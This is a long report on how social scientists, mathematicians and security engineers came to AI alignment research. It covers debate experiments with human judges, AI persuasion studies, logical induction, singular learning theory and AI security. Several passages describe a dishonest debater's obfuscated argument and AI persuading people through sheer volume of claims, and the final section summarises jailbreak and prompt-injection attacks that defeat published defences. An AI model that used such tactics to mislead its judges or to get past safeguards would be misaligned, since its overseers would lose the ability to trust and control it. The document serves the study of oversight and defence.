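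By 2020 the researchers had found a tactic they couldn't counter, the obfuscated argument. This is a long argument for a false conclusion that contains a mistake neither debater can locate. Suppose the debate is about whether a huge number can be divided into smaller factors. A standard test can prove that such factors exist without revealing them. The dishonest debater picks a value X and claims that the number has no factors below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, which may be infeasible for any computer. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

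Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to spot this trick. But they could construct subtler versions for every physics question they had studied, and almost any step the judge checked in these would be correct. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the result rests on a small number of debates within the team.

It still changed what Barnes and Christiano thought was worth studying. Debate works best for knowledge that someone can justify step by step, but a model may learn some things only from patterns in data. They had begun to look for other ways to trust such knowledge, and thought machine learning experiments or theory would probably help more than experiments with people. Less than two years after the call, OpenAI's own debate researchers had found a major problem that they did not expect social scientists to solve.

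### Human judges without psychology departments

Machine learning researchers continued the experiments. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman of New York University traced his research on debates with human judges to the original debate proposal and to related work by Irving, Askell, Barnes and others. Bowman co-authored four of the best-known debate studies from 2022 to 2024, so this research depended heavily on him and his collaborators for several years.

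The first two studies found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write convincing arguments for a right answer and a wrong one. Judges who had not read the whole text chose no more accurately with these arguments than without them. The team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and again the arguments made little difference. The team had built the first dataset for a machine learning goal, as a step towards training language models to explain both sides of a question.

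Later designs worked better, as Carro, Mester and colleagues recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate could beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. Their debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges who could not read the text, and helped more when the researchers selected debaters for persuasiveness. The benefit is unreliable when debaters have no private information.

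These language models removed the need for people to play the AI's part, which Irving and Askell had proposed as a substitute until machines could argue. A computer science group could now generate as many debates as it liked and pay strangers to judge them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues did this at Brown University for *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They planned to pay 400 judges $4.50 each, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict, so the judges' pay would total at most $2,000 before platform fees.

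Liu and colleagues' study built on the 2019 call, and its subject was plainly psychological. Two language models argued over which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side use extra length, professional jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to cling to the first thing they hear. Among 369 judges, these techniques shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. This probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges.

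Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the truthful side spoke first in the same two mysteries throughout, so those mysteries may have been easier.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people across five experiments on unfamiliar subjects such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. After judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Consultancy produced no improvement. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain was smaller and well within the range of chance. The main result is modest, since judges chose between only two answers and would have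 got half right by guessing. Accuracy also fell far short of the 90 percent that OpenAI's team had wanted, although the questions were different.

It is unclear whether debate needs human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found that debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percent. But language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate than the human judges, at 78.5 percent against 70.1 percent. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some AI judges and made others worse. If AI judges become reliable enough, developers will have less reason to employ people who study human judges.

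Carro and colleagues come mostly from computing departments and AI institutes. Their affiliations include two neuroscience laboratories but no psychology department. Although almost 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated metrics, the research that Irving and Askell wanted has survived, mostly without social scientists.

### Social scientists and persuasion

Some social scientists did come to AI safety by studying whether AI can change people's minds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people among its research areas. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes an earlier study in which the institute worked with the Oxford Internet Institute, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT to test 19 models on more than 76,000 participants.

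In June 2026 a related team, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

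In one experiment directly relevant to debate, Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to the length and speed of human replies, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Without those limits, AI had written about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims AI made in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

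This helps answer two of the 2019 questions. It suggests that untrained people respond to the sheer volume of claims, and that limiting the length of debates might make them safer to judge. But nobody argued the other side in these conversations, so they are closer to consultancy than debate.

The persuasion studies are better evidence that social scientists took up AI safety in general than that they took up alignment. Their methods come from social science, and one co-author, Christopher Summerfield, is a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford. But Hackenburg and colleagues present their results mainly as a warning about political communication and about who will control persuasive AI. The danger that a misaligned system could persuade the people auditing it is only one of several other concerns they mention. Social scientists were already running experiments on political canvassing,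 so they probably would have extended them to chatbots without an invitation from OpenAI.

### A second call

AISI's alignment team provides more direct evidence of uptake. Konstantinos Voudouris, who completed a doctorate in psychology at Cambridge in 2024, is "the cognitive scientist" on the team, according to the notice for a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026). The wording suggests that the team had only one, which roughly fits Gates's estimate.

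Psychologists outside AISI are now helping to recruit others. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues proposed a half-day workshop for the 2026 conference of cognitive scientists and called it a "call to arms". They cited Irving and Askell and wrote that cognitive science had so far played a limited role in developing the most advanced AI systems. The workshop's organisers include members of psychology departments at Harvard, Edinburgh and Oxford, and one organiser, Xavier Roberts-Gaal, is a doctoral student. The organisers planned to tell participants about funding from AISI, whose research fund had included questions about human judges since 2025.

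Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that every stage of alignment training relies on human judgements, and that researchers have barely examined the psychology of those judgements. Irving is one of the paper's five authors, so the new call still relies partly on someone who made the first one.

Even one post can influence what other people study. Voudouris has proposed that juries should judge debates, because jurors who make different mistakes can correct one another, although jurors who share a bias may reinforce it. Carro and colleagues tested the idea. They report that earlier experiments had used a single judge for each debate, so the question about groups on the 2019 list had gone untested for seven years. When several people judged a debate and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best result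 for human judges. Discussion was riskier, because in panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than mistaken minorities corrected theirs. In diverse panels, the opposite happened.

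## Why did mathematicians' involvement stay small for years and then grow?

In December 2014, MIRI released a technical agenda that gave mathematicians a list of open problems, more than four years before Irving and Askell's call to social scientists. MIRI retitled the agenda in 2016 to distinguish it from a second one about machine learning, according to a later note on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The new title gave the field its name, agent foundations. This field is mathematical research on idealised reasoning and decision-making, meant to clarify what an aligned agent would be.

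*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argued that tests alone could never justify trusting a system smarter than its designers, because it might pass every test and then find a strategy nobody had thought of. The designers would also need a precise statement of the problem they wanted the system to solve. One of the paper's examples was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe reasoned that no machine could play chess, because no position on the board forces the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search that tree, but a programmer who understands it can explain why a practical shortcut works. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent of Shannon's tree for intelligence in general.

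Much of the agenda dealt with four questions. How should an agent model a world that contains the agent? How should it make decisions? How should it reason about mathematical facts that it hasn't had time to work out? How can it reason reliably about a system more intelligent than itself?

Soares and Fallenstein deliberately chose topics that few people were studying. For example, they considered program verification crucial but left it out because it already had an active research community. This avoided duplicated effort, but it also meant that hardly any mathematicians could join by continuing their existing work.

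### Betting on unproved statements

MIRI's best-known result answers part of the third question. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π would say there is about a 10 percent chance that it is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains that ordinary probability theory forbids this answer. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory covers uncertainty about events such as coin tosses, but not uncertainty that more thinking would remove.

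MIRI's researchers already had two partial solutions. One recognised patterns in what can be proved, such as the fact that a program can't output both 3 and 4. The other recognised statistical patterns, such as the apparent randomness of π's digits. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), neither was very hard to achieve alone, but the simple methods for one seemed incompatible with those for the other. Scott Garrabrant developed logical induction while trying to combine them.

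The method treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the statement that day. As the days pass, a slow process proves theorems one by one. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. "Efficient" means that a computer can work out the trader's strategy in time that grows only polynomially with the number of days.

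Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7" as n grows, and a trader sells one share in each of these statements. If a tenth of the digits are sevens, as mathematicians expect but have not proved, the trader collects 30 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average. The trader's total profit would then grow without limit, which the criterion forbids, so the price has to approach 10 cents. If someone found a fast way to predict the digits, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to reflect it.

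This criterion weakens an older one. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had justified the laws of probability by showing that a bookmaker can't trap a consistent reasoner in bets that are certain to lose. But a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the reasoner can always set such a trap. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required protection only against bookmakers with limited computing power.

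They also proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion. A reader's comment below Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the main idea:

1. The algorithm simulates all the efficient traders and combines them into one large trader, which can exploit any prices that one of them could exploit.
2. Traders must adjust their bets smoothly as prices change. They can't switch suddenly from buying to selling when a price passes 60 cents.
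3. Because the bets are smooth, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices leaves the large trader with no bet worth making.
4. The algorithm finds those prices and uses them as its probabilities. The large trader can't exploit them, so none of the smaller ones can either.

The resulting probabilities often become accurate long before a proof is available. If a mathematician such as Ramanujan kept producing conjectures that turned out to be true, the algorithm would start giving new ones high probabilities before it could verify them. It can also assign reasonable probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. For "this statement's probability on day n is below 50 percent", the assigned probability stays extremely close to 50 percent, varying unpredictably between slightly above and slightly below.

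Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it has no way of selecting which questions are worth thinking about. The philosopher David Corfield raised this last point in the discussion of Yuan's post on a blog popular with mathematicians. He thought the most interesting issue was what gives a mathematician good reason to believe a particular conjecture. That reason is often an analogy with another field. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the paper, replied that the algorithm would pick up any analogy that an efficient program could write out as two matching lists of statements. Another mathematician doubted that many real analogies take that form.

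The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson also wrote about the result in *Stuff That's Happened*, noting that its central question had come up repeatedly on his blog. So MIRI had the attention of serious mathematicians in 2016, and Yuan hoped for more of it. But mathematicians could take an interest in a theorem without changing jobs.

### Why few mathematicians stayed

MIRI ran workshops for mathematicians and computer scientists during these years, but it doesn't seem to have published how many participants went on to do alignment research. Its hiring gives a rough idea of the scale. In 2017 it set a goal of adding ten research staff over the next two years, and in its 2018 fundraiser it reported that it had added two so far.

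According to *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), growth was slow because MIRI had until recently only known how to speed up its research with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician", and had needed recruits whose taste in problems was extremely close to its own. The work aimed at what MIRI called deconfusion, which means finding concepts that let people think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Someone who is good at proving theorems can't necessarily do this, because the hard part is deciding what the theorem should be about.

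Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was both MIRI's main critic and one of its funders. In 2016 it reviewed five recent results that MIRI considered noteworthy. It consulted eight outside academics and four technical advisers, and found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

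This verdict has weaknesses. The four advisers, Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt, all co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that year and so favoured a different approach. No outside academic saw logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. But Open Philanthropy had difficulty finding qualified reviewers, and one paper had only one outside reviewer because so few people had the right background. A young mathematician working on such a topic would have struggled to find examiners or a hiring committee.

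Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year but gave it $500,000. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) then announced $3.75 million over three years. MIRI was still hiring slowly a year later, which suggests that money was not its main constraint.

By then MIRI had shifted toward new research, which Soares said involved building software and looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. Good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, and Soares wanted to hire them quickly because recent progress in machine learning had alarmed many of the staff. MIRI also continued its work on agent foundations. It began to keep new results private by default, which made it harder for outside mathematicians to build on them.

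In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the new programme, a search for an alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed". His judgement did not cover agent foundations. In 2023 MIRI adopted a strategy that puts policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI (2024) explained that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, but that governments now seemed more likely to act.

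During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one employee defended the agent foundations team as a clear success whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee may be right about the ideas, but as an appeal to mathematicians, agent foundations seems to have produced a small group that depended heavily on one employer.

In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy, who had written one of the papers in Open Philanthropy's review, tried to recruit from outside that group by advertising for a researcher to work on a mathematical theory of learning agents. One open problem concerned traps, actions that an agent can't undo. An agent that learns by trying everything will eventually fall into one, so a theory of safe learning has to explain what the agent can do instead. The job paid between $60,000 and $180,000 a year, and the typical candidate would have a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical computer science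 or theoretical physics.

Kosoy placed the advertisement on two forums whose readers already cared about AI risk. When a reader suggested a website where mathematicians look for jobs, Kosoy replied that the plan was to reach a wider audience later, partly because learning how academic hiring works would take a lot of effort. The job did not require experience in alignment, but few mathematicians without that experience would have seen the advertisement.

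The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded in 2021, took up a question close to logical induction. Mathematicians often estimate things they can't prove, for instance by treating prime numbers as if they were random. The centre's researchers want to make such heuristic arguments rigorous enough to apply to neural networks. They could then estimate the chance of a disastrous output too rare to show up in testing. According to Resolution, an alignment organisation founded in 2026, this research has been generating conjectures in complexity theory that complexity theorists might be able to settle. They can work on these conjectures without sharing the centre's taste in problems, whereas much of MIRI's work required mathematicians to share MIRI's.

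### The geometry of neural networks

Singular learning theory gave mathematicians another way to work on alignment, one that started from the neural networks companies were already building. The Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory using algebraic geometry, the study of shapes that polynomial equations define.

Classical statistics assumes that every setting of a model's parameters produces different predictions. The model's error then rises in every direction around the best setting, like the sides of a bowl. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption. For example, if a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is always zero, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect. These settings form a cross, and the point where its two lines meet is a singularity.

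This affects how complex a model effectively is. For a classical model with d parameters and n training examples, statisticians can score a region of parameter settings with the approximation

F ≈ nL + (d/2) log n,

where L is the average error at the region's best setting. The first term penalises error and the second penalises complexity. An ideal Bayesian learner favours the region with the lowest score. Watanabe showed that in singular models a number λ, the learning coefficient, replaces d/2:

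F ≈ nL + λ log n.

λ is 1 for a two-parameter bowl but only ½ for the cross, the same as for an ordinary model with one parameter. A network with billions of parameters can likewise be much simpler than its size suggests, which may help explain why large networks do well on examples they haven't seen.

The formula also predicts sudden changes during learning. With few examples, a crude solution with a small λ can have the best score. As examples accumulate, the error term grows faster than the complexity term, so a more accurate and more complex solution eventually has the better score. The worry for alignment is that two solutions can fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other inputs. Measuring λ might distinguish them even when their test scores are similar.

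Researchers at the University of Melbourne and at Timaeus, a nonprofit founded in 2023, turned λ into something they could measure. They start from a trained network and let its parameters wander at random, with a preference for low error and a pull back towards the starting point. They then calculate

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average error while wandering − error at the start).

If the error hardly rises, many nearby settings work almost equally well and λ is small. Bends in the curve of λ over training can reveal stages in what the network learns. Timaeus has since used related methods to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples, and has begun to test whether changing those examples can steer what the model learns.

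It is unclear how much the theory explains about these measurements. Watanabe's results describe an ideal Bayesian learner, while companies train networks by gradient descent, which may not favour the same solutions. The founders of Resolution, several of them from Timaeus, also acknowledge that the theory may show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for.

Timaeus presented singular learning theory as a bridge between alignment and established fields such as mathematics and physics, and planned a graduate-style course at Melbourne. Within months it had organised or scheduled events in Berkeley, Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford. Its research director, Daniel Murfet, was a Melbourne mathematician who had worked on algebraic geometry and mathematical logic. He left academia in early 2025, according to his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for alignment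 researchers.

Murfet gave up a tenured post to apply singular learning theory to alignment full time, according to Resolution. The decision was probably easier because the theory was close to Murfet's own field and because Murfet had already directed research at Timaeus for more than a year while still employed by the university. MIRI's recruits rarely had a subject that both their departments and their alignment colleagues would recognise.

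At least one student followed a similar path. Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll* describes a researcher who wrote a master's thesis on singular learning theory under Murfet in 2021 and now works on AI safety in a job that Timaeus helps fund. This is only weak evidence of a second generation, because the student's supervisor was also a leader of the field.

### Resolution and the Fields medallists

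Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. It brought Timaeus researchers together with members of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, the team behind the Alignment Project's grants. Its chief scientist is Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2019 call for social scientists. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It later announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far. Of this, $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing it needs.

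Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that theory could add to AI companies' experiments, which can only test existing models, none of them superintelligent. A theorist can model a much more capable system mathematically and ask whether a method of supervising it would still work. Irving's example was the obfuscated argument, a problem that had stalled OpenAI's debates between people. It is easy to describe mathematically but has no good solution.

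Resolution's researchers hope to prove that some training methods make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, given enough data and training time. Such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. They therefore plan to prove theorems under simplifying assumptions, then make real training fit those assumptions as closely as they can.

Much of the money will pay for AI systems to do the research. Resolution's founders expect theory to be well suited to automation because a proof provides a check that an experiment can't. They also suggest that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, which the best people still do better than AI. Choosing definitions is close to the deconfusion work that MIRI found hard to hire for.

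In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, and announced a move to OpenAI's safety team. "I'm trying to direct people into AI safety as much as I can," Tsimerman said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Two months later Tsimerman co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and thinks mathematicians could help prove that systems of many AI agents won't behave in unintended ways.

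Most prominent mathematicians who spoke publicly about AI in 2026 had a different concern. Sixteen of them published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which had over 130 signatures when it appeared, as Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reported. The declaration's *Signatories* page later listed 4,443. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for the correctness of their work, according to the Lorentz Center, which hosted the workshop where the idea began. It also asks for more public oversight of the technology industry and, as The Next Web reported, tells policymakers that companies have a strong commercial incentive to exaggerate what their products can do.

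Rodrigo Ochigame, who co-organised the workshop, criticised OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In comments published by Silicon Reckoner, Ochigame objected that outsiders had no access to the model and that OpenAI had not properly credited related ideas.

In September, 25 Fields medallists went further, accusing AI companies of harming mathematics by treating its open problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026) published their statement as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists value a famous problem mainly for the understanding that people gain while working on it. They fear that a flood of rapid solutions will leave students without problems to learn from and earlier researchers without credit. They call the goals of the companies and of mathematicians "severely misaligned". Tsimerman didn't sign, but Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal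 the same year, did.

Neither statement opposes alignment research. The medallists describe their complaint as one of several alignment issues facing society, but they are applying the word to a conflict between companies and a profession, which theorems about neural networks won't resolve. Their criticism may also make mathematicians less willing to join a company such as OpenAI, which would give independent institutes an advantage in recruiting them.

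### Better problems, money or AI's success

Better problems are a likely cause of the first part of the growth. Singular learning theory let geometers use their existing knowledge and check the results on real networks, and agent foundations had offered neither opportunity. The general excitement about language models after 2022 surely helped too, and the evidence doesn't separate the two effects. AI's success at mathematics can't explain this early growth, because Timaeus began in 2023 and Murfet left Melbourne in early 2025, before AI systems could do much research mathematics.

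Money explains the scale of the growth in 2026. No organisation could plan for dozens of theorists without a grant like Resolution's, which took only six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. But MIRI's experience shows that money alone doesn't produce recruits. Resolution's founders say the field is short of experienced researchers and admit that their own hiring may worsen the shortage.

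AI's success best explains why interest spread beyond specialists in 2026. It convinced Tsimerman that the profession was in danger, and Resolution's founders cite it as a reason they started when they did, so the growth in funding is also partly a result of AI's success. But it also prompted thousands of mathematicians to sign a declaration about protecting their discipline, so it doesn't automatically lead people to alignment. Tsimerman's public appeals and the new posts may influence which response mathematicians choose.

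The growth of 2026 is too recent to count as sustained work. Resolution's staffing target is for 2028, and it hasn't yet shown that it can attract a second major funder. It doesn't currently plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring. Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students because he is concerned that they would be training for a career that may not exist. Other institutes and university departments will have to train most of the next generation of mathematicians if the field is to have one.

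## What happened when alignment was presented to security engineers as an adversarial problem?

Mathematicians who wanted to work on alignment had few posts to apply for, whereas security engineers had so many well-paid offers that organisations worried about AI risk struggled to hire them. People in those organisations have asked the profession for three different things. They wanted engineers to protect AI systems, especially their weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), from theft. They wanted people to find inputs that make models misbehave. They also wanted researchers to think about a misaligned model the way security engineers think about an intruder.

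A security engineer usually begins with a threat model, a description of who may attack, what they can do and what the defender has to protect.

| Request | Who might attack | What they can do | What the defender protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI systems and their weights | Anyone from petty criminals to states | Try dozens of different routes to the weights | The weights and the secrets behind them |
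| Find inputs that make models misbehave | A user, or someone who can plant text where a model will read it | Try thousands of wordings | Users' data and money, and the developer's rules |
| Treat a misaligned model as a possible adversary | The model | Unknown, and perhaps increasing | People's control over the model |

A misaligned model is the only entry in such a table that is directly about alignment, but it is hard to specify because nobody knows what goals it would have or how capable it would be.

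### The security mindset

In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) described opening an ant farm, a children's toy that came with a card instead of ants. The owner wrote an address on the card, and the company posted the ants. Schneier, a security expert, noticed that the company would send live ants to anyone. Good security professionals notice such things constantly, and can't walk into a shop without seeing how they might steal from it.

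Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, applied the idea to alignment in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between a security professional called Coral and a philanthropist called Amber. Coral points out that a program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them made it misbehave, random inputs would hit one about once in 10²³⁰⁰ tries, which would never happen in practice, even at a billion tries a second. An intelligent attacker who understands the program might still find one. Coral thinks the attacker's search matters more than the attacker's hostility, because any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined. A capable AI system looking for ways to reach its goal would be such a process, even without any ill will.

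Coral contrasts the security mindset with "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. A paranoid programmer who fears that someone will steal the password file encrypts it and hides the key. A programmer with the security mindset has the computer store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that a thief can't simply decrypt, so the system no longer relies on keeping the file secret. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to remove assumptions in the same way. If a system might improve itself overnight, its designers should make it stop and wait for approval after a fixed amount of improvement, so that they don't have to guess how fast it will improve.

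Paul Christiano also saw a close connection between alignment and security. According to *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, he argued that all alignment problems are security problems, and vice versa. An AI system has to stay reliable when people attack it, and attackers will probably cause any severe failure deliberately before it arises naturally. Today's attacks therefore provide early evidence of such failures. Yudkowsky thought the main difficulty was building a system that never searches for harmful plans. Christiano was also more hopeful about learning from experience, and expected researchers to be able to reproduce problems such as reward hacking in harmless models and measure whether a remedy worked. This disagreement affects recruitment, because security engineers can start attacking today's models immediately, while designing a system that never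 runs a dangerous search is not an established job.

Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, was a discouraging appeal to security engineers. Coral claims that the mindset is a rare talent, separate from intelligence and programming ability, and that a project building something new and dangerous needs a founder who has it. She says an outside adviser would achieve almost nothing. One reader objected that Yudkowsky had little evidence that the talent is innate, and offered PayPal as a counterexample because it succeeded largely by fighting fraud that its founders had not expected to face. Another reader, who defended the dialogue, conceded the point about evidence. A third asked why the company in the story couldn't put a copy of its system in a sandbox and pay people to break it.

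### Guarding the weights

Zabel and Muehlhauser made a more practical request in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), where GCR stands for global catastrophic risk. Both worked at Open Philanthropy, which had been looking without success since February 2018 for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded. Senior people in the profession told them that demand for talented experts exceeded supply. Such experts could earn six or seven figures running large teams, and a funder's unusual mixture of tasks would do little for their careers.

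Zabel and Muehlhauser therefore asked people who already cared about AI risk to consider becoming security engineers, perhaps by training at Google or in a government agency, rather than trying to persuade security engineers to care about AI risk. They estimated that catastrophe-focused organisations, including AI projects, could use 3 to 15 such people at the time. They thought demand would probably exceed 25 within ten years and might exceed 75.

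Their argument concerned alignment only indirectly. They expected states and other attackers to try to steal from leading AI projects. A successful theft could give advanced AI to a careless or malicious developer, or intensify a race that left too little time for alignment research. Security engineers could help prevent theft without working on alignment themselves. One of the post's several suggestions, made only briefly, is that a security mindset might be useful in alignment research.

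At least one reader acted on the post, reporting in a comment that it had prompted a successful application for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google. In May 2022 Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team, co-wrote a follow-up with the governance researcher Lennart Heim. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* again urged readers to take the subject seriously. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours added the field to its recommended paths in *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023).

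Interest in security careers eventually grew enough that *We need non-cybersecurity people too* warned against an oversupply. The mentor who wrote it had spent years telling people in IT careers that they needn't retrain as machine learning researchers, and was now often asked how to retrain in cybersecurity. But many of those moving into security were already concerned about AI. Uptake in the sense that applies to mathematicians or psychologists would require security engineers to move into alignment.

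*Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 report from the policy research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, gave the work a detailed threat model. According to a summary of the report by Irregular, a security company run by one of the co-authors, the team identified 38 ways to attack and estimated which would be feasible for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. They also defined five security levels. A company can use these to decide which attackers it is trying to keep out, and then check whether its defences are adequate.

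A later RAND report extends the framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. These are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. An engineer can do all of this work without knowing whether the model is aligned.

### Safety becomes security in Britain

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a press release, the government also announced a new team on criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office.

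Some journalists took this as a retreat, as in Meyer's (2025) headline, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* pointed out that safety also covers misinformation from chatbots and AI's effects on society, though it quoted Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* raised a different concern, interpreting the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and national security uses of AI.

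The headlines were misleading about alignment. In a statement to Parliament ten days after the announcement, Kyle warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute went on to lead the Alignment Project. The new name is therefore poor evidence that alignment work had declined or that security engineers had taken it up.

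### Paying people to break models

Some researchers were attacking machine learning systems long before anyone asked them to help with alignment. Nicholas Carlini presented that history as a warning in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk he gave to alignment researchers as "a computer security person". Researchers could make an image classifier label a photograph of a cat as guacamole by changing the photograph in ways no person would notice. After almost 10,000 papers, they had made very limited progress on preventing this.

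Carlini showed how easily researchers can fool themselves. One defence had appeared at a leading security conference, but its inventors had tested it with an attack that made the classifier more accurate. When Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character of code, accuracy fell to 5 percent. He expected claims about language models to be even harder to check. A competent researcher could test an image defence in two days, but nobody knew how to do the same for a language model.

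*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) supports that warning. It tested 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets round the developer's restrictions. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads for a user. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. But researchers in the field often reused fixed lists of old attacks, or ran general attack programs without adapting them to the defence.

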